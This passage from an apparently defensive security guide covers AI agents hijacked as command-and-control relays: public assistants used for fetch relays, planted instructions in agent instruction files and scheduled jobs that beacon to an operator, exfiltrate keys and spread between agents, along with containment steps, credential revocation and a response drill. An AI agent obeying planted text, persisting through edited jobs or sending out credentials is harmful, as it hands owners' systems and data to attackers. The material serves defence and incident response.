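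A small team could reasonably stop after protecting the instruction files, as long as people already review its code. An attacker might still hijack one session and damage the project, but would have no easy way to issue new commands or return the next day. The reader is harder to build and would interrupt the programmer more. It makes more sense for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day or whose container must hold something valuable.

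### Relays through somebody else's AI

None of these changes stops a fetch relay through a public assistant such as Copilot. The provider controls that assistant and can make it less useful to an operator in three main ways.

The first is to require a login, which gives the provider an account to close. MITRE's links are incomplete here too. It connects identity checks (AML.M0019) to relays that use an AI service's API but not to those that use its web page, where anonymous access matters most, although it does connect logging to web-page relays.

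Rate limits mainly restrict malware that checks in often. Malware that checks in every five minutes makes 288 requests a day, so a daily limit of 50 per visitor would stop it after about four hours, but malware that checks in every half hour makes only 48 and stays under the limit. The provider can also limit requests to each destination site, since several infected machines may use the same one.

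Providers can also disrupt the channel by restricting which addresses they open. For anonymous visitors, the provider could open only pages already in its search index and show a stored copy. The operator's server would then receive no data through the requested address, and a new command would not get through until the provider updated its copy. Anonymous visitors would lose breaking news, private links and pages generated from their search terms, but the provider could keep those features for people who log in.

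A company that owns no agent can still restrict which of its machines and programs contact AI services. A payroll server probably doesn't need any of them. On staff laptops, the company could let only the approved browser and coding tools connect. This would stop malware that opens an assistant in its own hidden window, but not malware that takes over an approved program. Blocking all AI services is simpler, but Clinton warns that staff whose requests are refused will adopt agents in secret, with no monitoring and usually no off switch.

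A supplier's agent, or an employee's personal one, may also have access to company data. The company can't put that agent in a container, but it controls the accounts the agent uses. It can grant access to one folder instead of the whole drive and set that access to expire. It can also issue the agent's identity through the system it uses for staff, and revoke the identity there. Clinton suggests asking vendors to demonstrate such controls in the company's own systems. The company should treat messages from a supplier's agent to its own agents as it would email from a stranger, because it can't tell what the supplier's agent has been reading.

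## Shutting down a live relay

A company that suspects a relay has to cut off the operator without destroying the evidence of what the operator did. At first it may not know which form the relay takes, or whether there is one at all, since most alerts are false. Disconnecting a laptop for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false, so it is a better first step than wiping the laptop.

### What the published guidance covers

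*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current advice of NIST, the American standards agency. It separates containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes whatever would let the attacker stay or return. It gives no detailed procedure because the details change too often for a fixed document.

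The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. According to ASIS, a professional body for security managers, the paper recommends handling AI security within established frameworks, including incident response, instead of inventing new ones.

Two documents with more specific guidance disagree about what to do first. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to stop the program and review its transcripts later. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, recommends making forensic copies before containment. A running agent can do more damage, but stopping it or resetting its memory can destroy evidence. Cutting the network first is a reasonable compromise because it closes the attacker's channel and leaves the files in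 place.

### The order of work

1. Isolate the machine or the agent's network access. This blocks new commands and keeps more data from leaving. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the company has no machine to disconnect and has to suspend the agent's accounts and connections instead.
2. Preserve the evidence. Responders copy the prompts, the model's replies, the tool logs, the instruction files and the list of scheduled tasks. They should do this before anyone asks the agent what happened, because it may rewrite its memory file as it answers. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping the raw output, since a model may respond differently to the same input next time.
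3. Stop the agent and its scheduled tasks. An isolated agent can still delete files or carry out a command it received earlier. The tasks may be in the agent's own scheduler or in the operating system's.
4. Revoke every credential the agent could reach. Isolation has no effect on a key the operator has already copied.
5. Look for conventional malware. An implant like the one in Zenity Labs' demonstration keeps working after the agent stops. If the agent had a shell and its logs have gaps, rebuilding the machine is safer than searching it.
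6. Restore the instruction files from a known good copy. The copy must predate the moment when the agent first read the planted text, which may be weeks before the alert. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. Responders should also remove the email, document or skill that carried the text, or the agent may read it again on its first day back.
7. Check other agents that exchanged messages with this one. Planted text can pass between agents, as the AgentWorm tests showed. If the agents write to each other often, the company should stop them all before restoring any, because one that still carries the text could reinfect a clean one.

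The order can change. If the agent is deleting files, someone should stop it at once and accept the loss of some evidence. If the logs show that keys have already left the machine, a colleague should start revoking them while the others are still copying files.

Some teams prefer to leave an attacker active in a controlled environment and watch. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment this way can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or reach other systems, and they advise consulting the legal department first. The delay is especially hard to justify when the agent holds real credentials.

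Responders who use AI to read the evidence risk a second prompt injection, because the logs contain the planted instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running this analysis in an isolated environment. The analysis also doesn't require giving the model a shell or web access.

### Revoking credentials

The list of credentials should cover everything the agent could reach, even if the logs show it using only one or two. OpenClaw lists the agent's own login, the secrets on other machines that can control it, and the keys for its model and chat services. An agent running with its owner's permissions may also have read browser sessions, cloud keys and developers' server login keys.

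Staff should issue replacement credentials from a clean computer, since the operator may be able to read anything they type on the infected one. Changing a password often leaves existing logins active, so staff also need to end open sessions and revoke connected apps' permissions. Some of OpenClaw's credential changes take effect only after a restart. The simplest check is to try the old credential and confirm that the service rejects it.

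An operator may have used a stolen credential to create something that still works after the credential is revoked, such as a second key or an email-forwarding rule. Responders have to look for these in each service's own records, starting from the date of the first planted text.

A company that doesn't know which of its programs share a key may hesitate for days before revoking it. Embrace The Red recommends making sure in advance that the company can replace an agent's credentials, ideally automatically.

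### Why deleting the chat or restarting may not work

Deleting a conversation removes the planted text, along with what may be the best record of the attack. It does not remove an edited instruction file, a scheduled task or an added chat connection, and the agent will read the instruction file again when it restarts.

OpenClaw has changed how it handles scheduled checks since HiddenLayer's demonstration. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the checks are now jobs in a database, and that the software no longer reads the heartbeat file while running. The upgrade tool copies supported text from the old file into a job and archives the original. If an attacker edited the file before the upgrade, the planted lines may now be in the job, and a responder who deletes the file would not remove them. Restarts also leave edited jobs unchanged.

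Each job can also hold notes that the agent may update during a run, so a responder should list all the jobs, including disabled ones, and read their instructions and notes. The archived heartbeat file is useful evidence, but restoring from it is risky because it may contain the planted lines.

OpenClaw's incident page lists several kinds of configuration change for owners to review, but doesn't mention scheduled jobs or instruction files. An owner who followed only that page could replace every key and restart the agent, and the planted job could then send the new keys to the operator, unless the recommended security audit happened to flag it.

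### Where to cut each form

| Form | What ends the channel | Who can do it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-store relay | Disabling the account or key | The AI provider | The malware and the intruder's other ways in |
| Fetch relay | Blocking the operator's site at the provider, and removing the malware | The provider for the site, the victim for the malware | If only the site goes, malware that may switch to another one |
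| Hijacked agent | Stopping the agent and cleaning its stored instructions and tasks | The agent's owner | Stolen credentials and any implant |
| Attacker-run agent | Removing the agent and closing the intruder's access | The victim | Other malware, and changes to the victim's own agents |

A victim can cut off an infected machine by isolating it, without waiting for the provider. The provider's action matters for infected machines that nobody has found yet, including those at other companies. For example, Microsoft reported that SesameOp labeled its records in the OpenAI account with each machine's name. Such records could help a provider identify other victims, so a company that reports an account should ask the provider to save the contents before deleting the account.

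Ordinary malware removal is mostly enough for an agent run by the attacker. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes a commercial tool that finds OpenClaw installations and removes their components and services. Cleanup is harder when the intruder used an agent that the company had installed. The company will probably want to keep that agent, so somebody has to check its saved conversations and settings for instructions the intruder left behind.

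### Reporting to an AI provider

Security teams sent the two best-documented reports, Microsoft's on SesameOp and Check Point Research's on Copilot and Grok, directly to the providers. Neither published account includes how long a provider took to act. Both reports came from well-known organisations, so they show little about how fast a provider would respond to a small company. A victim should therefore plan as if the provider will act last.

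A provider can act on a report more easily if it can match the details to its own records. For a message-store relay, it needs the key or account identifier found in the malware and the times of the connections, with the time zone. For a fetch relay, it needs the operator's web address and the prompt. For a hijacked agent, the planted text and any request numbers from the logs would help it search for other victims. Whoever files the report should mention if the key seems to belong to an innocent customer, and should send a working key through a secure route, since anyone who intercepts it could use it.

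The company may also have to notify regulators and the people whose data it lost. The Coalition for Secure AI lists several European and American laws with strict deadlines and advises getting legal counsel. The company should tell its lawyers about the incident on the first day, even if the technical work is unfinished.

### What 144 check-ins mean

Suppose an always-on assistant reads a planted instruction at 09:10 on Monday and checks in every 30 minutes from 09:30, or 48 times a day. By the time an analyst notices at 09:10 on Thursday, the operator has had 144 chances to send a command. If the analyst spends the morning confirming the alert and isolates the laptop at 14:40, the operator gets another 11.

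The table assumes that the operator leaves a command every time, the agent obeys one command in ten, and each attempt is independent of the others.

| Time from planted instruction to isolation | Check-ins | Chance that the agent obeys at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 144 | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 48 | 99% |
| 4 hours | 8 | 57% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 19% |

Cutting the delay from three days to one removes two-thirds of the operator's chances to get a command through but barely changes the probability that at least one succeeds. It still limits the damage, because an operator who searches a machine step by step gets less done in one day than in three. The company has a fair chance of preventing the first successful command only if it isolates the machine within hours.

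Isolating the laptop sooner also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a single task collected the stored keys and sent them out. If that happened at 09:30 on Monday, isolating the laptop at 10:00 would not recover them. The company would still have to revoke the same credentials and search for the same implants as it would after three days, though it would have fewer logs to read.

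These numbers apply only to an agent on that schedule. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of one hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models, which would halve every count. A sleeping laptop misses check-ins, and an operator with a chat connection doesn't need them, so responders should count the actual contacts in the logs.

### A drill that tests the shutdown

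The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with hands-on drills that test containment and measure response times. A drill for relays needs a copy of the company's agent with dummy credentials, and a company-owned web server to stand in for the operator's.

Before the drill, a tester adds a harmless scheduled instruction that makes the agent open a page on that server. The tester writes it directly into the agent's files, because an injection might fail and the drill is meant to test the responders. A second task on the machine restores the instruction if someone deletes it, and a second test agent receives a copy in a message. The tester then waits until the server has recorded several visits. Otherwise, a lack of visits at the end of the drill wouldn't show that the responders had stopped the agents, since the instruction might never have worked.

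The responders receive only an alert about the unfamiliar address. They carry out the full sequence, including finding the person with authority to disconnect the agent, ideally outside working hours. They also look up how to report to the provider and draft the report, but don't send it.

The tester scores them on the following:

- The minutes between the alert and the agent's last visit to the server.
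- Whether their copies of the logs identify the planted instruction and when it appeared.
- Whether every dummy credential has stopped working.
- Whether they found the second task and the second agent.
- Whether the server stays quiet after they restore the agents and reconnect them.

The last test should run for at least a day after both agents restart. Even then, 48 check-ins with no traffic to the server would be consistent with an agent that still obeyed the instruction up to about 6% of the time, if each check-in were independent. Because hijacked agents sometimes ignore their instructions, the tester should also open the files and task lists to confirm that everything planted is gone. If the instruction is still there, the team has failed the drill, even if the server received no traffic.
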